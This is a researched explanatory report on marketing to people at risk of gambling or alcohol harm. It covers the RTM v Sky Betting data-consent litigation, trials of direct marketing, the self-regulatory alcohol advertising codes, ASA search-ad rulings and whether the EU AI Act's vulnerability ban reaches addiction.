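Clean Up Gambling and AWO sent the ICO a legal complaint based on Christl's research. In September 2024 the ICO reprimanded Sky Betting for processing people's data through advertising cookies without their consent. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports that the company claimed on its website that it never shared data outside its group for other companies' own marketing.

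The appeal judgment does not mention the reprimand. Sky Betting admitted that its method of obtaining consent to cookies was inadequate in the early part of the period covered by RTM's claim, before the 2018 changes. But its evidence was that cookie data was used for adverts on social media and other websites, whereas RTM was complaining about emails, phone calls and special offers. The admission therefore did not make the emails unlawful.

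For someone who sees betting adverts on Facebook, as the Australian volunteers did, the cookies could matter more than the emails. The objective test is also useful here, because if a banner offers no way to refuse, consent is defective for everyone who clicks it, and the regulator can act without finding out who is addicted.

Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers there judged 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites to be breaking data protection law. They audited 624 sites, and 24% gave visitors no way to turn off tracking, according to The News International's *86% of UK gambling sites are breaking data privacy law* (2026). The ICO has not made the same finding about each site. Better banners would help people who want to refuse tracking, but would do little for someone who, like RTM, clicks whatever will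 make the banner go away.

### What the courts still have to decide

The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, which has not yet decided RTM's claims about fairness and the other data protection principles. The Court of Appeal at first left open whether RTM's July 2017 agreement met the four conditions when judged objectively, and whether the High Court had in effect already approved the 2018 process. Warby had given his views on both questions in a draft judgment, but withdrew them to hear further argument.

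RTM then asked to appeal to the Supreme Court, which gave him permission "in part" on 28 September 2026. The UK Supreme Court's case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues: whether consent has a subjective element, when an appeal court may decide a point without hearing from one side, and when it may send a case back to a different judge. The page does not specify which of these the justices agreed to hear, so it is unclear whether the objective test is under review. The procedural issues suggest the Court of Appeal made a further order after April that RTM considers unfair.

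If RTM wins on any of his claims, he will still have to show what the unlawful marketing cost him. He says it made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. Collins Rice had left compensation for a later hearing, so no court has yet decided how much of RTM's gambling, if any, the emails caused.

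## Does marketing cause people at risk to gamble or drink more?

Nobody can know whether RTM would have gambled less in 2017 without Sky Betting's emails, but researchers can compare groups of people who receive different amounts of marketing. These comparisons suggest that gambling marketing increases betting, at least in the short term. There is weaker evidence that it affects people at risk more than other customers, and hardly any on whether personalising the marketing adds to the effect.

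### The opt-out trial

The most direct test was an Australian experiment reported in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 400 people who typically bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop receiving direct marketing. They picked about 60% at random and asked them to opt out of emails, texts, notifications and calls from every betting company they had an account with. The control group carried on as usual. For two weeks in August 2023, both groups answered a survey every 48 hours about their bets and any harm from betting, such as distress.

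| Average per person | Control group (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Amount staked over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | −39% |
| Harms per survey, out of 10 | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the University of Bristol press release *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, Rockloff called the result "clear evidence". The paper is less consistent. According to its abstract, opting out "appears to be associated" with less betting and harm, but according to its discussion, direct marketing amplifies both.

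The main problem is that the table covers only 227 of the 400 people. Another 22 answered none of the surveys, and the researchers dropped 151 people, about six in ten of the opt-out group, who sent no proof that they had opted out. The control group didn't have to send proof. People had to send a screenshot for each betting account, which was more work for those with more accounts, so the people dropped may well have been heavier bettors.

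For this bias to explain the whole gap, the 151 people who didn't send proof would have had to stake about A$231 each on average, twice the A$113 average of the 96 who did. This rough calculation assumes that if opting out had no effect, the whole opt-out group would have averaged about A$185, like the control group. Such a large difference is possible, but the 96 had similar PGSI scores to the control group, so the bias could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Comparing everyone as originally assigned, whether or not they sent proof, would have avoided the problem.

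Participants also knew whether they had opted out, and they reported their own betting. Someone who has just told six bookmakers to stop sending marketing may treat that as the start of a break from betting. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, as expected if people's resolve wore off, but the gaps in spending and harm did not narrow significantly. Rockloff and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. They also did not measure other gambling, so participants may have spent some of the money they didn't bet on slot machines instead.

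However, some people who opted out probably still received messages, for instance from tipsters paid to promote a betting company, which would make the measured effect too small. The trial is good evidence that direct marketing increases betting, but it does not reliably show by how much.

### Betting adverts at the World Cup

A British study with different weaknesses reached a similar result. The BBC and ITV shared the 2022 men's football World Cup, and viewers couldn't choose which channel showed a match. ITV showed four to six gambling adverts per match and the BBC showed none. McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, asked 365 men in England who bet on football to look up their bets each day and enter them in a survey. The men placed 16% to 24% more bets around ITV matches than around BBC matches, depending on how much time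 before and after the match the researchers counted.

The men did not know what the study was testing, and McGrane and colleagues had registered their plan in advance. But the study covered only 48 matches, and an exciting match affects all 365 men at once, so the result is less certain than thousands of data points would normally make it. ITV's advert breaks may also have given viewers time to bet on their phones, whatever the adverts were for.

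### Do adverts only move customers between brands?

Vaughan Lewis, the former gambling executive, told peers that advertising is mainly about competition between brands. The alcohol industry similarly argues that marketing makes people aware of particular brands but does not increase drinking overall, according to *Immediate effects of alcohol marketing communications and media portrayals* (Stautz, Brown and colleagues, 2016). The argument has some merit, because the men in the World Cup study had an average of six betting accounts each, and a free bet from one company may only determine which app they open.

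If adverts only moved customers between companies, people would place the same number of bets in total. Both gambling studies counted bets with any company and found more betting when people received more marketing. This is good evidence that adverts do more than move customers, though an advert can both take a customer from a rival and prompt an extra bet.

The World Cup study counted only bets placed around matches, so a man who bet at kick-off instead of the next morning would add to the count without betting any more that week. This is less of a problem in the Australian trial, which covered a full fortnight.

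Companies' own sales figures are little help in answering this question, because a company estimating uplift, as DraftKings did, can't tell whether a customer would otherwise have placed the bet with a rival or not placed it at all.

### Advertising spending and searches for help

Vargo, Hopp and colleagues (2025) at the University of Colorado looked for the effect across whole populations. In *From Ads to Addiction*, they compared spending on online gambling adverts with Google searches about gambling problems over a decade. Searches were higher when spending was higher, particularly after sports betting began to spread across the United States in 2018.

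We can't tell from this correlation what causes what. Companies spend more on advertising where they expect more people to bet, so high spending may be a result of demand. The opening of a new market can also raise both figures. John Ayers of the University of California San Diego and his colleagues found that searches for help rose by about 23% nationally as online betting expanded, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. The biggest increases came after online sportsbooks launched, according to University of Michigan (2026). Adverts increase around a launch, but people also become able to bet from home at any hour, and either change could lead to more searches.

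Vargo and colleagues found that legality itself made no significant difference to searches. That would count against this explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with Ayers's result. Searches are also an imperfect measure of harm. American betting adverts often carry a helpline number, so more adverts could have the good effect of prompting more searches, even if nobody gambled more.

Data on which adverts each person sees would avoid some of these problems but add another. Betting adverts are targeted at people who are likely to bet, so heavy gamblers would see more of them even if the adverts had no effect. Better targeting makes this misleading correlation stronger. Researchers need differences in exposure that are unrelated to the person, such as those created by telling a random group to opt out of adverts, or by which channel happens to show a match.

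### Alcohol adverts, craving and drinking

Stautz, Brown and colleagues combined seven laboratory experiments, with 758 students in total, that showed people adverts and measured how much they drank. Students who saw alcohol adverts drank slightly more than those who saw other adverts, by 0.20 standard deviations (plausible range 0.05 to 0.34). For men, the researchers put this at between 0.4 and 2.7 extra units of alcohol, which could mean a few sips of beer or more than a pint.

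Heavy drinkers may not react the same way. *Impact of alcohol-promoting and alcohol-warning advertisements on alcohol consumption* (Stautz, Frings and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial with heavy-drinking young adults. According to a summary by the Behaviour and Health Research Unit at Cambridge, the adverts did not change how much participants drank, but did increase positive emotion and a tendency to approach alcohol rather than avoid it. *The Cognitive and Behavioural Impact of Alcohol Promoting and Alcohol Warning Advertisements* (Brown, Stautz and colleagues, 2015) reports an online experiment with 373 adults. It found no overall effect on attitudes or on whether people chose an alcohol voucher as a reward, but heavier drinkers' automatic attitudes to alcohol became slightly more positive (a standardised effect of 0.15).

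There is better evidence that adverts increase craving in people with alcohol dependence. Witteman, Post and colleagues (2015), in *Cue reactivity and its relation to craving and relapse in alcohol dependence*, showed 79 patients in a Dutch detoxification clinic five minutes each of alcohol and soft-drink adverts. Median craving on a 100-point scale was 14 after the alcohol adverts and 5 after the soft-drink adverts. This effect is large relative to how much the patients' responses varied (partial eta squared 0.29), but 14 is still a low score, and 39% of the patients showed no increase. Craving might have been stronger somewhere that alcohol was available.

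None of the advertised brands were on sale in the Netherlands. The adverts therefore made patients want alcohol in general, which counts against the claim that alcohol marketing only affects which brand people choose.

It is less clear whether craving of this kind leads to relapse. After leaving the clinic, the patients noticed about five alcohol adverts a day, and nearly half drank within five weeks. Neither the number of adverts they saw nor their craving in the clinic predicted who would drink. But only 37 of the 58 patients who kept an advert diary returned it, and those who didn't return it were more likely to have drunk, so the diary data underrepresent patients who relapsed.

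*The effect of alcohol marketing* (Langley, Leonardi-Bee and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 11 studies of people with or at risk of an alcohol problem. Only one, a small experiment with young heavy drinkers, tested whether adverts affected drinking, and it found no apparent effect. Langley and colleagues still conclude that an effect is "likely". The craving results make an effect plausible, but "likely" is too strong when the only direct test didn't find one.

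### Do people at risk respond more strongly?

People with gambling problems tend to say that marketing makes them gamble more. *The association between gambling marketing and unplanned gambling spend* (Wardle, Critchlow and colleagues, 2022) reports British surveys in which about a third of sports bettors said that marketing had prompted them to spend money they had not planned to, as did most people with gambling problems. The difference between these groups is real, but people who bet every day have more chances to bet soon after an advert, and they may receive more adverts. People are also not very good at explaining why they did something.

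The Australian trial could have provided better evidence, since 54 of its participants scored 8 or more on the PGSI. But Rockloff and colleagues did not report results by risk group, and they could have detected only a very large difference because just 22 of those who opted out were problem gamblers. McGrane and colleagues screened out men with a history of gambling problems to avoid harming them, although 39 of the 365 participants still scored 8 or more. This caution is understandable, but it limits the evidence about the people whom marketing may harm most.

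Marketing could do more damage to people at risk even if they respond no more strongly than anyone else. In the Australian trial, the control group staked 64% more than the people who opted out. If marketing raised everyone's stakes by that proportion, it would add A$32 for someone who would otherwise stake A$50 and A$640 for someone who would otherwise stake A$1,000.

### Does personalisation add to the effect?

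The largest relevant trial, described in *Big Data and Marketing Analytics in Gaming* by Nair, Misra and colleagues (2013), measured profit. It randomised about 1.5 million customers of the casino company MGM Resorts, whose chief marketing officer was one of the researchers. Targeting offers with a new model brought in $1 million to $5 million more profit per campaign than the company's existing targeting, or about 20 cents for each dollar spent on marketing.

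The trial shows that better targeting can increase a casino's profit from its customers, but not that it made them gamble more. Some of the extra profit could have come from sending fewer wasted offers or winning customers from rivals. The trial also compared one form of targeting with another, so the difference between targeting and no targeting could be larger.

For alcohol, the closest evidence is an online experiment by Hollett, Fairclough and colleagues (2024), *Exposure to preference‑matched alcohol advertisements from national sports broadcasts*. They showed each of 345 Australian drinkers one of five adverts, chosen at random, and found no overall change in craving. For 107 people, the advert happened to show a type of drink they liked. In this group, craving rose among higher-risk drinkers, who had an AUDIT score of 8 or more (an effect of 0.60 standard deviations), but hardly changed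 among lower-risk drinkers (0.03).

If a crude match like this can increase craving, an advert based on years of purchases might increase it more. But the difference between risky and lower-risk drinkers only just reached significance, and intentions to drink did not clearly change. Hollett and colleagues compared each person's craving before and after the advert, without a group that saw no alcohol advert. They also did not test whether matched adverts had more effect than unmatched ones. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence on its own.

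### An experiment that could settle it

A gambling company could run the experiment with customers who already receive personalised offers and agree to take part. It would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would keep receiving personalised offers. The second would receive the same number of offers, worth the same amount, but with standard content and at random times. The third would receive no marketing.

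Comparing the first two groups would show what personalised content and timing add, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of ordinary marketing. Nobody would receive more offers than before, which matters ethically. The company could also move anyone who showed signs of serious harm into the group without marketing.

A company also uses its model's scores to choose which customers get the most offers, so it should save each customer's score before the trial starts. If stopping the offers prevented more harm among high-scoring customers than among low-scoring ones, the company would have been sending the most offers to the people most harmed by them.

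The trial should last at least six months and compare participants by the group they were assigned to. Researchers would need participants' bank records, with their consent, to count losses at every gambling company and check whether any extra spending at one company was diverted from its rivals. They would also need Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) scores from before and after the trial, and the dates of any self-exclusions.

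It would have to be large, because gambling spending varies so much between people. In the World Cup study, the standard deviation of weekly spending was about twice the average. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

A trial would need about 16 × (2 ÷ 0.1)², or 6,400, people in each group to detect a 10% difference in average spending. Detecting the same difference among people at risk alone would require 6,400 people at risk in each group. Adjusting for what each person spent before the trial would reduce these numbers, but a trial would still be far beyond most university budgets. A large gambling company could run one more easily, and may already withhold offers from a random group of customers to measure uplift.

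## What alcohol advertising codes cover and leave out

In Britain, Australia and the United States, the most detailed rules on alcohol advertising are in self-regulatory codes, which the advertising or alcohol industry runs for itself. These codes cover in detail what an advert may show and how many children may see it, but they contain very little about adults at risk, such as people who are trying to stop drinking. This gap matters because alcohol adverts increased craving in patients at a Dutch detoxification clinic.

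### Who writes and enforces the codes

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which represents advertisers, agencies and media companies, writes the British code for adverts outside television and radio. CAP's *Alcohol* contains the code's rules on drink. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides complaints. It can tell a company not to run an advert again, and it publishes its rulings, but it cannot fine anyone.

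The alcohol industry pays for all of Australia's Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code (ABAC) scheme, according to ABAC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The committee that oversees the scheme has an independent chair, a federal health official, and the heads of trade bodies for brewers, distillers, winemakers and advertising agencies. A separate panel, which always includes a health expert, decides complaints. If the panel upholds a complaint, the company has five business days to withdraw or change the advert. If the company refuses, ABAC reports it to the state's liquor licensing authority, which gives the panel more leverage than a trade association would have alone.

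The American code belongs to the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), a trade association. It covers spirits and DISCUS members' beer and wine brands. Under DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025), complaints go to a board of at least five DISCUS directors or their nominees, so drinks companies judge other drinks companies. If the board finds a breach, it publishes the decision and "urges" the advertiser to change or withdraw the advert. A company that fixes the problem within three business days of an informal complaint avoids a hearing and stays anonymous.

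### Rules on content and age

All three codes ban adverts that encourage excessive drinking or present alcohol as a route to success. The British code also bans any suggestion that drinking can overcome boredom or loneliness. ABAC bans adverts that show someone having more than four standard drinks in a day or ten in a week, or that portray abstinence negatively. Under the American code, adverts must not show drinking games or drunk people, and should include a responsible drinking message where practicable.

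The other main concern is age:

| | Britain (CAP) | Australia (ABAC) | United States (DISCUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum adult share of the audience | 75% aged 18 or over | 80% aged 18 or over | 73.8% aged 21 or over |
| Youngest person who may be shown drinking | 25 | 25, with a few exceptions for real people in real settings | 25 for models and actors; 21 for celebrities and influencers |
| Age controls online | Tools that target by age and interests | Any age restriction the platform offers | Date of birth before direct contact with a user; age data for automated ad buying |
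| Marketing to people who ask a company to stop | No rule in the alcohol section | Company must not send them direct marketing | Company must let them opt out of direct marketing |

The British code bans alcohol adverts in any medium where "more than 25% of its audience is under 18", whereas the American code sets a minimum share of people aged 21 or over, based on the census. Drinks Intel reported that DISCUS and two other spirits associations raised this minimum to 73.8% after the latest census, replacing the 2010 figure of 71.6%. The standard became stricter because the American population had aged. A website whose visitors match the age profile of the whole population therefore meets it, and with a million visitors could show a vodka advert to 262,000 people under 21.

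The 73.8% test matters less on Facebook and similar platforms, where an advertiser can restrict an advert to adults, which the DISCUS code accepts as an alternative. For automated ad buying, data suppliers should check people's ages against at least one additional source under the code. According to the code, the data that platforms sell to advertisers can include people's app activity and in-store purchase history. A purchase history could show that somebody buys three bottles of vodka a week, but the code's rules on automated buying cover only age and the content around the advert.

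Companies must be able to prove that they met the age rules. In September 2025 the ASA criticised AU Vodka over an influencer's post. ASA's *Alcohol the young* explains that the company could show that 50.9% of the influencer's audience was aged 18 to 24, but not how much was under 18. Nobody asks drinks companies what share of their audience is dependent on alcohol, so an advert shown only to adults in recovery would fully meet all three thresholds.

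### What the codes offer adults at risk

Under the British code, advertisers should take care not to exploit people who are "mentally or socially vulnerable". This could cover an adult with a drinking problem, but the ASA has mostly read it as a rule about the content of adverts. In a briefing for policymakers, ASA (2024) explained that its content rules protect vulnerable adults, and described the rules on placement and targeting as limits on what children see. CAP's *Age-restricted ads online* (2025) likewise treats responsible targeting as keeping adverts away from children and teenagers.

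In January 2021 the wine merchant Reserve Wines sent an email with the subject line "friend, forget Dry January", referring to the campaign that encourages people not to drink for a month. The email offered six bottles as "a survival kit". Reserve Wines told the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) that only people who had signed up for its marketing would have received the email. The ASA still found a breach, because the email suggested that alcohol would help people through a hard month of lockdown.

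The second ruling, ASA's *Global Brands Ltd* (2025), concerned an Instagram advert for the ready-mixed drink VK that read "Doing Dry January? One won't hurt, right?" The company said it had not targeted vulnerable consumers. The ASA replied, in effect, that the advert's wording targeted them because it addressed people who were taking a break from alcohol. The ASA also linked the phrase "one won't hurt" to peer pressure and relapse.

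The ASA treated people taking a break from drinking as worth protecting, which is encouraging. But in both rulings, the ASA did not look into who had received the advert. If VK had used a picture of the bottle and the price, and had shown it only to people who had recently searched for help with drinking, the ASA would have had no wording to object to. It could still have invoked the clause on vulnerability, particularly as the code applies in spirit as well as to the letter, but somebody would first have had to find out how VK had chosen its audience.

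ABAC has a more definite rule, which bars companies from delivering alcohol marketing directly to anyone who has "sought removal from the marketing list". The rule entered the code in 2023 as part of changes that AdNews' *New Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code* (2023) described as partly meant to "protect the vulnerable". A complaint two years later shows how hard the rule can be to rely on.

ABAC's *Liquorland/Flybuys Direct Marketing via email and app* (2025) concerns a complaint from a person dealing with alcohol dependence who kept getting offers from the bottle shop chain Liquorland through the loyalty scheme Flybuys, by email and in its app. The complainant said they had used Flybuys' online chat to ask it to stop. Flybuys said it could not find the conversation without the person's membership details. The panel dismissed the complaint because it could not establish what had happened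 in the chat.

The panel could hardly have found a breach on that evidence. But the rule only works if the person at risk makes the request in the right way and can prove it, and Flybuys' own account of its system suggests that this is easy to get wrong. Hiding an offer in the app does not count as opting out. Unsubscribing from a Liquorland email stops Liquorland's offers through Flybuys, but not those of other alcohol retailers in the scheme. Someone who uses the chat to opt out must go through a virtual agent, wait for a human one, and then give their full name, date of birth and member number. The panel said that such systems need to be intuitive to be effective, but did not test this one.

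The rule works when the evidence is clear. In ABAC's *The Wine Vault Telemarketing* (2025), the panel upheld a complaint against a company that had kept marketing to someone after a request to stop. The usual consequence of a breach is an instruction to stop, whereas breaking Australian law can bring a financial penalty. ACMA's *The Wine Group pays $200,000 for spam and telemarketing breaches* reports that the communications regulator penalised a different wine seller, which had texted people who had tried to unsubscribe. The regulator's chair said people opt out "sometimes for deeply personal reasons".

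The American code requires companies to get a person's consent before sending them direct digital marketing and to let them opt out later. It also states that alcohol advertising is for adults "who choose to drink". Taken literally, that phrase would exclude people who have chosen not to drink, but the code's detailed rules do not require companies to find out who these people are, or to act on the information if they already have it.

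### One advert under three codes

Suppose a whisky company runs a Facebook advert with a photograph of a bottle, the price and a button to an online shop, and restricts it to people over the legal age. A woman of 45 used to buy the whisky every week and is now trying to stop drinking. Facebook predicts that she is likely to buy, so it shows her the advert 60 times in a month.

The advert's picture, price and audience age all comply with the British code. She could complain that the company had exploited a vulnerable person, but the ASA would have to extend the clause on exploitation to cover how adverts are delivered as well as how they are worded. She would also struggle to show that the company knew anything about her.

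The advert passes ABAC's content and age rules too. If she complained about seeing it 60 times, ABAC would probably class the complaint as outside its scope, as it did with two complaints about the frequency of alcohol advertising in 2025. The mailing list rule would help if the company had emailed her after she asked to be removed. It is less clear whether the rule covers adverts in her Facebook feed. If the company had uploaded her email address to Facebook after her request, she could reasonably argue that it was still marketing to her directly, but if Facebook had chosen her from all Australian adults, the company could reply that it had never selected her.

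The American code gives much the same result. Facebook has her date of birth, so it can check her age. The advert shows nothing irresponsible, and the right to opt out covers only direct marketing. The code doesn't limit how often one person may see an advert.

She could also use Facebook's setting for seeing fewer alcohol adverts. *What you can do*, a guide from Australia's Alcohol and Drug Foundation, recommends it to parents. But her request would go to Meta, not the whisky company, so it wouldn't put her on the company's list of people who have asked it to stop.

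The advert as described therefore breaks no clear rule in any of the three codes. With the words "one won't hurt" added, it would probably break the rules in Britain, even if only light drinkers saw it.

A modest change to the codes would help some people who want alcohol marketing to stop. The codes could require companies to give Facebook a suppression list of everyone who has opted out of their marketing by email, text or app. This would cost very little, but it would not help people who had not opted out, and someone who had bought from ten companies would still have to contact all ten unless the companies shared a list.

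### Forty thousand adverts and a hundred decisions

The number of adverts makes it hard to rely on complaints. Researchers working with FARE searched Meta's advert library for the year to November 2022. FARE's *Alcohol companies ply community with 40,000 alcohol advertisements a year* reports that they found 351 advertisers running 39,820 distinct alcohol adverts on Facebook and Instagram in Australia, or about 765 new adverts a week.

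Among the adverts placed by alcohol retailers, 91% had a button leading to information on how to buy, and 66.7% had one marked "Shop Now". But retailers placed only 8,731 of the adverts, while producers such as Diageo and Heineken placed more than 27,000. The retailers' "Shop Now" adverts therefore numbered about 5,800, or 15% of the total, which doesn't support the claim by FARE's Caterina Giorgi that "most ads" had a link that instantly sells alcohol. Giorgi is more convincing when she says that someone can cross the street to avoid a bottle shop but cannot do the same on social media.

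The count measures how many different adverts companies made, not how often people saw them. An advert shown to one suburb counts the same as one shown to the whole country, and the total doesn't rise when the woman sees a whisky advert 60 times.

ABAC received 196 complaints in 2025, and its panel made 103 decisions, 52 of which found a breach. If companies still place as many adverts on Meta's platforms as they did in 2022, the panel made roughly one decision for every 390 of those adverts. That advert count excludes packaging, television and other websites. About a third of the complaints fell outside the code. The largest group of these concerned religious offence, mostly over a beer called Hanuman, the name of a Hindu god.

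ABAC also checks adverts before they appear. Its staff reviewed 2,766 items in 2025 and rejected 282, and the panel found no breach in anything they had cleared. The check is compulsory for signatories' adverts on television and radio, outdoors and in cinemas, but optional online, where most breaches occur. Even if it were compulsory online, it could not help the woman in the example, because a reviewer cannot know that a platform will later show an advert to one person 60 times.

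Successful complaints tend to concern things anyone can see. The Drinks Business' *Alcohol brands under fire for irresponsible social media ads* (2025) describes a post for the drink FourLoko in which a man pours a can into his mouth from above, and a Bargain Booze video starring Father Christmas. The ASA upheld the complaint about the video even though the retailer had restricted it to adults, partly because Facebook and Instagram do not check ages reliably. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DISCUS Gives Emodka Vodka a Thumbs Down* reports that members of the public in the United States complained about a vodka sold in a yellow ball decorated like an emoji, whose appeal to children anyone can judge. By contrast, only the recipient sees a run of whisky adverts in a feed, and each advert looks harmless on its own.

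### The case for self-regulation

The industry's best argument is that companies obey the codes. DISCUS's *Distilled Spirits Council Issues New Edition of Code of Responsible Advertising* reports that its members have complied with every decision of the review board for several decades. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has repeatedly praised the code. ABAC's signatories, who account for 88% of alcohol producers' media spending, have an equally good compliance record. DISCUS also argues that its code is stricter than any rules the government could impose, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech. This is a serious point in the United States, where a European-style ban would be hard to defend in court.

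Self-regulation can also be quick. ABAC takes an average of 19.5 business days to decide a complaint about an advert, and it has dealt with at least one fault in automated advertising. In early 2025, parents complained that alcohol adverts were playing before children's podcasts. The advertisers had not wanted this, but the podcasts were in the wrong category and the automated buying system relied on that label. ABAC worked with the podcast platforms and an online advertising body to tighten the classification, and received no more complaints about podcasts that year.

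The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) found that the average number of alcohol adverts British children saw on television fell from 3.2 a week in 2010 to 0.7 in 2023. It concedes that much of the recent decline is due to children watching less television. A better measure is the number children see as a percentage of the number adults see. This fell from 39.9% to 16.4%, though the drop might partly reflect children's viewing falling faster than adults'.

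None of this evidence concerns adults at risk. A compliance rate measures how often companies follow the panel's decisions. If the code has no rule about heavy drinkers, a company can comply fully while sending them most of its adverts. ABAC reports 98% compliance with upheld decisions, but its own count of two refusals out of 52 breaches gives 96%. An outside firm found the scheme to be "self-regulatory best practice" in a review that ABAC commissioned.

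Critics also doubt that an industry will regulate itself strictly when a product is selling well. The Dalgarno Institute, an Australian group that campaigns against alcohol and drug harm, cites an alcoholic drink based on a popular soft drink. ABAC had approved its marketing in advance, then took almost four months to decide that the product appealed to children. Alcohol Change Australia, a coalition, argues in its *Alcohol marketing position statement* (2023) that marketing can trigger a desire to drink in the people most at risk of harm, and it wants the government to take charge of the rules.

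Government control would not help much if ministers simply copied the existing codes into law. The fines would be bigger, but the woman in the example would still see the same 60 adverts.

### Bans and limits on personal data

Norway and Lithuania ban almost all alcohol advertising by law. Such a ban stops an advert without anyone having to work out whether the person seeing it is at risk, how often they saw it or what the company knew. Ireland's narrower Public Health (Alcohol) Act 2018 restricts adverts in places such as public transport and the streets around schools, and keeps them off daytime television. These limits protect children fairly well but do little for an adult looking at a phone in the evening.

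The World Health Organization's *Restricting digital marketing in the context of tobacco, alcohol, food and beverages* (2023) concludes that comprehensive restrictions on alcohol marketing are likely to protect health more than partial ones. Foreign adverts are difficult to restrict, since a Norwegian can follow an American whisky brand on Instagram. The WHO suggests that a country could apply its law to any advert visible there, but warns that authorities may struggle to enforce such a broad rule. They can more easily enforce rules against local importers and shops, because foreign brands usually rely on them to sell their products.

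For countries that do not want a ban, the WHO suggests forbidding companies to target vulnerable groups, or requiring them to aim their adverts away from those groups. It notes that companies have the technical means to avoid targeting people with drinking disorders and people who abstain, but it found no law requiring this.

A duty to avoid advertising to people with drinking disorders would require the company or the platform to draw up a list of them, which could leak. The list would also contain mistakes, as the gambling risk models did, though anyone listed wrongly would only miss some offers.

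The WHO's other option is to stop companies using personal data for certain kinds of advertising, which would need no list. The whisky company could still advertise beside a cocktail recipe or a bar review, but it could not use the woman's past purchases, and Facebook could not use her clicks to predict whether she would buy. She would see about as many whisky adverts as other people who read the same things. To work, the rule would have to cover the platform's ad delivery as well as the company's choice of audience. It would also need an exception for age, because the codes rely on personal data to keep adverts away from children.

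With a limit on advertisers' use of personal data, drinks companies would lose some sales, and small distilleries might suffer most because they can't afford to advertise to everybody to find a few customers. FARE's *Changing how alcohol is marketed online* quotes Alicia, who has been sober for 12 years and wishes she could opt out of the alcohol adverts that interrupt her music. The limit would not remove those adverts, but advertisers could no longer use what she bought 12 years ago to play her more of them.

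## Laws and rulings on targeting vulnerable adults

On 28 October 2026 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against a British advert for the "Top 15 Betting Sites UK" because it had appeared when someone searched for "self-exclusion bookies". The advertiser, Optival Ltd, runs a comparison website and is an affiliate, a business that promotes gambling companies and sends them customers. The ASA reasoned that a person making this search probably wanted to limit or stop their gambling (Evans, 2026, *ASA upholds complaint over betting affiliate ad targeting self-exclusion search*). It found a breach of rule 1.3 of the advertising code (*ASA Rules Against Affiliate Ad On Self-Exclusion Search*, 2026), which requires advertisers to behave responsibly towards consumers and society.

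The ASA's earlier rulings on alcohol and Dry January depended on what the adverts said. The words "Top 15 Betting Sites UK" would probably have been acceptable beside a search for football odds, so this time the ASA objected to who was likely to see them.

### Why a search term is easier to police than a score

Optival said that it had not targeted the phrase and that the platform's automated matching must have been responsible. This is plausible because search advertisers choose keywords, but with "broad match" the platform also shows the advert for searches it classes as related. A company that bids on "best bookies" can reach someone looking for a way to be barred from bookmakers. Advertisers can also supply negative keywords, which stop an advert from appearing on searches that contain them.

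In another case from 2026, the ASA upheld a complaint about a casino comparison site whose advert appeared after a search for "help with gambling". The site's owner, Smart Gravity, had a list of negative keywords covering addiction and safer gambling, and said it had no commercial interest in reaching people who wanted support. The ASA found that the list did not remove the risk created by broad matching, and said it expected gambling advertisers to have "very robust controls".

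Lists of blocked words will always have gaps. Lovin Malta reported that the casino company Casumo told the ASA it had left "unsubscribe" off its list because it associated the word with mailing lists, not with people trying to quit. Narrower matching would be safer but would miss some ordinary customers.

These breaches were easy to prove because the search and the advert appeared on the same screen. The ASA did not need to know who had made the search, whether that person had a gambling problem or what the advertiser had intended. A test search by a campaigner would have led to the same ruling.

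Suppose a casino's model gives a woman a high uplift score because she deposits at 4am after losing, and the casino emails her a free bet. The email looks like any other, and she does not know she has a score. If she complains, the casino can truthfully reply that she agreed to receive marketing. Showing that it singled her out would require her scores, other customers' scores and a record of who received which offers, and the ASA has no legal power to demand these.

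Its reasoning could still apply to her case. The ASA asked whether the advertiser's controls were good enough, and a regulator with access to the casino's records could ask the same about a promotion model.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover addiction?

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to a law against exploitative scores. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers only systems whose objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban do not bind the courts.

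DraftKings' reported model chose among American customers, so the Act would not apply to it. The Act could apply to an online casino in Ireland that used the same method.

The casino's model would almost certainly count as an AI system, because it learns from past records to predict how each customer will respond. A rule written by staff, such as "send a bonus to anyone who has lost €1,000 this month", probably would not. The casino could therefore avoid the ban by using a cruder method that might do just as much harm.

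The vulnerability requirement is the most difficult. The Act's list is closed, and addiction is not on it. The guidelines discuss addiction mainly as a harm that AI can cause, for instance through a game that gives children unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. To protect an adult with a gambling problem, a lawyer would have to fit the problem under one of the listed grounds:

| Customer of the Irish casino | Possible ground | How strong is the argument? |
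|---|---|---|
| Has dementia and deposits through the night | Disability | Strong |
| Has had a diagnosed gambling disorder for years and lost a job over it | Disability | Reasonable, but open to dispute |
| Has borrowed heavily to keep gambling | Economic situation | Fairly strong |
| Gave up betting last year and is now well and solvent | None that clearly fits | Weak |

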